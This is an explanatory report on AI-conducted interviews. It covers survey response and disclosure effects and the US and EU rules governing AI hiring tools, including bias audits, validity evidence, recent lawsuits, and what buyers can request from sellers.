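The skew could also run the other way, since angry customers may be the keenest to talk. The limited evidence suggests that automated calls lose more people than human interviewers do, but it doesn't show which people. In *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?*, a survey of 12,017 people helped by a non-profit, robocalls, an older technology, had a 92 percent lower consent rate and a 91 percent lower completion rate than human callers, and each completed interview cost 88 times as much. NORC's pilot suggests that modern AI interviewers still lose more people than human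 ones, though probably by a much smaller margin. The samples in the SSRS study were too small to show whether the people who finished were typical of the panel.

### What people tell a machine

People may also change their answers to suit whoever is asking. The studies that Tirumala and colleagues reviewed suggest that people are more honest with software about embarrassing facts. Tamme, Schilling and Hantel (2026) cite an experiment in which people were more willing to open up to a virtual human, apparently because they felt less judged. Their paper, *Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education*, is a plan for a study in which an AI would phone students about their course. In another experiment, with 634 people, text interviews drew out more embarrassing information than voice interviews, so a company with sensitive questions may do better to text its customers than to phone them. Marlar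 and Leon note that the advantage of software could shrink if it sounds convincingly human.

Tirumala and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which people answering by keypad gave more extreme positive ratings than people answering in other ways. In a 1997 experiment described by Tamme and colleagues, people rated a computer more favourably when the same computer asked the question. If AI interviewers have similar effects, satisfaction scores will be too high, especially when the software asks about its own performance, as it did in the SSRS study. A customer might still find it easier to criticise a rude employee to a machine than to one of the employee's colleagues.

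Some companies also score the mood of a call, and people sound different when they talk to software. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), the voices of 139 people interviewed by an AI were less positive and much less animated than those of 24 people interviewed by a human. A company that judges mood from the voice could therefore record a drop when it replaces human callers with software, even if customers feel the same as before.

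## What the law requires employers and sellers to show

Most of the law on AI interviewers concerns hiring rather than research, because a hiring interview can decide whether someone gets a job. The oldest rule requires employers to have evidence of validity only when one group passes much less often than another. The newer rules mostly require notices, records or published pass rates.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must show or do | In force in early December 2026? |
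|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines (US, 1978) | Employers | Evidence of validity, if there is adverse impact | Yes, but the EEOC plans to withdraw them |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Employers and employment agencies | Impact ratios from a yearly independent audit | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act (Illinois) | Employers | Notice, explanation and consent | Yes |
| Civil Rights Council rules (California) | Employers and their agents | No set proof, but bias testing counts as evidence | Yes, since October 2025 |
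| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | Employers and sellers | Notices, reasons, human review and documentation | No, starts January 1, 2027 |
| AI Act, ban on inferring emotions (EU) | Employers and sellers | Must not do it at work or in hiring | Yes, since February 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules (EU) | Employers and sellers | Accuracy, bias checks, documentation and human oversight | No, starts December 2, 2027 |

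### Validity, once adverse impact appears

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination in the United States. An employer can break it unintentionally by using a neutral-looking procedure that screens out one group disproportionately, which lawyers call disparate impact. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, explain how an employer can defend such a procedure. They cover interviews as well as written tests.

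The Guidelines generally don't require evidence that a procedure works unless it has an adverse impact. If it does, the employer must change the procedure or show that it is valid. An employer can show validity with a study linking scores to job performance, or by showing that the procedure samples the work itself, as a phone interview does for call-centre jobs. An employer can also show that the procedure measures a trait the job requires, which is the hardest of the three to prove.

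The employer has to provide this proof even if a seller built the software. It may rely on the seller's study, but only if the people in that study did substantially the same work. Promotional literature does not count as evidence under the Guidelines. In HireVue's study of 1,124 workers, the correlation with performance was statistically significant at each of the five employers, which is the usual test under the Guidelines. Another call centre could probably use those results after analysing its own jobs, but a hospital hiring nurses probably could not.

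The Guidelines may not last much longer. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they are based on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to Mondaq, the department would presume that selection procedures are job-related and hold employers liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". An AI interview with no validity evidence would probably pass that test, since questions about work plausibly reveal something about a worker.

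Former leaders of the EEOC and other agencies disagree with the opinion. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they criticise it for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that no other justice joined. They argue that the Supreme Court has for many years treated the ban on disparate impact as enforceable.

The federal government has already dropped the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. For private employers, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its proposal to the White House for review in October. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC does not appear to have published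 a final rule by early December.

*Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) points out that withdrawing the Guidelines would not remove liability for disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII itself in 1991. Applicants can still sue, and judges don't have to follow the Justice Department's opinion. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reports that experts advise employers to keep doing validation studies and adverse-impact analysis.

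### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool produces scores, the ratios are based on the share of each group that scores above the median. The required calculations don't cover age or disability.

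The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, although it may have a problem under Title VII. The law also doesn't require evidence that the score predicts anything.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the employer can take 200 of them to the next stage. If it chose them at random, 100 men and 100 women would get through on average, for an impact ratio of 1. About one random draw in 14 would give a ratio below 0.8. About 100 of the 200 would be better at the job than the median applicant.

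Suppose the employer uses an AI-scored interview instead, and the scores correlate with job performance at .24, the average in HireVue's study. About 127 of the 200 would be better than the median applicant. But if women score a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men on average, 114 men and 86 women would get through, a ratio of women to men of 0.75.

A bias audit would report a ratio of about 1 for the hat and about 0.85 for the interview. The interview's ratio compares the shares who score above the median (46 percent of women and 54 percent of men), not the shares who get through. The audit would therefore miss the pass-rate ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths line, and would leave out the 100 and the 127. The hat would look better on the audit alone, and the employer could use it under the Guidelines because a procedure without adverse impact needs no proof of validity.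 A validity study that reported only the correlation of .24 would leave out the gap between men and women. An employer needs both the correlation and the pass rates at its own cut-off, and then has to look for a way of scoring that narrows the gap without losing much prediction.

In a December 2025 audit, New York State's Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

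According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An employer that ignores the law is therefore harder to catch than one that posts an incomplete audit. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, so an employer can decide that its interview scores are one factor among several and that it has nothing to publish. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

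### Illinois and California

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has applied since January 2020 to employers that ask applicants to record video interviews and use AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must tell the applicant that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get the applicant's consent. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days. An employer that relies only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must also report to the state each year the race and ethnicity of applicants who advance and those who don't.

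The Act doesn't require the employer to show that the analysis is accurate, and it sets no penalty of its own. It covers video interviews, so a phone interview like PSG's seems to fall outside it. The Illinois Human Rights Act covers interviews in any format. Since January 2026, it has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions and has banned uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect.

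California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, extended them explicitly to automated decision systems on October 1, 2025. If such a system has an adverse impact, the employer must show that the system is job-related and necessary for the business. The rules don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently, and what it did about the results. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. The Council also warns in the rules that software analysing tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by race, sex or disability.

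A second set of California rules takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules fall under the state's privacy law and apply only to businesses that law covers. If such a business uses software in place of human judgment in hiring, it will have to notify applicants and let them opt out, unless it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception comes closer than most of the new rules to requiring that a tool work, though it doesn't define "works."

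### Colorado's law, before and after

Colorado passed a much more demanding law in 2024. It would have required risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. The state postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, according to the National Law Review.

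Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. An employer must tell applicants beforehand if it will use software that materially influences the decision. If it rejects someone, it must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can ask for the product's name, version and developer and the kinds of personal data it used, and can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, look at the primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. For an interview, that presumably means watching the recording or reading the transcript, which would be a change for an employer that never looks at low scorers.

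An applicant can have incorrect personal data corrected, but not a score or an opinion. If the software transcribes "can't promise" as "can promise", the applicant may be able to get the transcript corrected, but the law doesn't oblige the employer to correct the score. The applicant can get the score corrected only through the human review.

Sellers must give employers a description of the product's intended uses, training data, known limitations and known risks, along with instructions for monitoring it. They must also notify employers of any update likely to affect the results materially, which is useful because a change of model can shift pass rates. Sellers can withhold trade secrets but must say that they are doing so.

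The law does not cover software that only summarises or presents information for a person to review, if it produces no score, ranking or other inference that influences the result. An AI interviewer that gives a recruiter a transcript might therefore be exempt from most of these duties, but one that ends the interview when an applicant fails a requirement might not, because ending it can decide the outcome.

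Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. The state was still writing the detailed rules in the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

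### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. Its seller will have to manage risks, check training data for bias, document the system, and state its accuracy in the instructions. Sellers of hiring tools assess their own compliance. The employer will have to monitor how the software performs, assign a competent person to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is in use.

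None of this applied in December 2026. Amendments the EU passed that year moved the start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The Act may not require sellers to show validity, because it requires accuracy without specifying what a system should be accurate about. A seller could report how well its scores match human raters' scores, as HireVue does, without showing that either set of scores predicts job performance. Standards bodies may settle this before the rules take effect.

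Under draft European Commission guidelines, a tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision, when its output heavily influences who advances, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. American and British companies that use AI to assess candidates in the EU may also be covered, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

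The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2, 2025, and the amendments did not change that date (EduVerse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). The ban extends to job applicants, according to CDT's *EU AI Act Explainer* (2025). The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban therefore covers interview software that infers nervousness from a trembling voice, with narrow medical and safety exceptions, but not software that infers it from the words "I was terrified" in a transcript, because text isn't biometric data.

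Outside work and education, emotion recognition is high-risk rather than banned, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. Listen Labs, which says it captures emotion from consumers' voices and faces, can therefore still sell that feature for market research in the EU, but will have to meet the high-risk rules later. Since August 2026, sellers of conversational software for hiring, research or customer calls have had to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

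### Lawsuits over interview tools

Few of the known cases depend on whether an interview score is valid. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, filed in 2023, an applicant sued under a Massachusetts law that bars employers from making lie detector tests a condition of employment. CVS's video interviews scored applicants on qualities including "reliability, honesty, and integrity", according to the National Law Review's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025). The law's definition of a lie detector includes devices used to give an opinion on someone's honesty.

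A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2024, and Baker and CVS then reached an individual settlement, so no court decided whether the software was a lie detector. Several other people have since filed similar claims. Under this theory, liability depends on the purpose of the score, so showing that an honesty score was inaccurate would not help the seller. The easiest way to avoid the risk is to stop selling honesty scores.

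The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, applicants alleged that HireVue collected such scans during video interviews without proper consent. In February 2024 a federal judge in Chicago let most of the claims proceed, but no ruling on the merits appears to have followed. HireVue dropped facial analysis in 2020, and a product that scores only transcripts gives applicants much less basis to sue under the Act.

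Discrimination claims bear more directly on validity. The complaint against Intuit and HireVue includes such a claim, but no decision on it is public. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens applications, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that an applicant could sue the seller as an agent of the employers that used the software. No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI interview score is valid under Title VII. In such a case, the employer would need the kind of validity evidence that buyers seldom request.

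### What a buyer can ask for

Professional standards go further than the law because they apply whether or not there is adverse impact. The main US standards are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from three associations of researchers and psychologists, and SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). In 2023, SIOP recommended holding AI-based assessments to the same standards as any other test. Scores should be job-related, consistent, fair and predictive of later performance, and the developer should document how it produced them. These standards are voluntary, but the Guidelines refer to professional standards, and expert witnesses use them in court.

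A buyer can turn them into requests before signing a contract.

| Request | What doesn't answer it |
|---|---|
| A validity study in a similar job, with the number of people, the measure of performance and the uncorrected correlation | Agreement with human raters, or pass rates in a later interview |
| The correlation between two interviews with the same applicants | Proof that the same recording always gets the same score |
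| Correlations among the separate scores, if the buyer will use them separately | A list of the qualities the product rates |
| Pass rates by group at the buyer's own cut-off | Average score gaps, or ratios from another employer's applicants |
| Transcription error rates for different accents and speech disabilities | One overall error rate |
| The model versions behind each of these figures, and notice before a change | An audit of an earlier version |

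If the seller has no validity study for a similar job, the buyer can run its own, but the study needs roughly 130 hires to give a useful result. Smaller employers can pool their data, which the Guidelines encourage. Either way, the buyer should hire some people without looking at their scores, so that the study includes low scorers.
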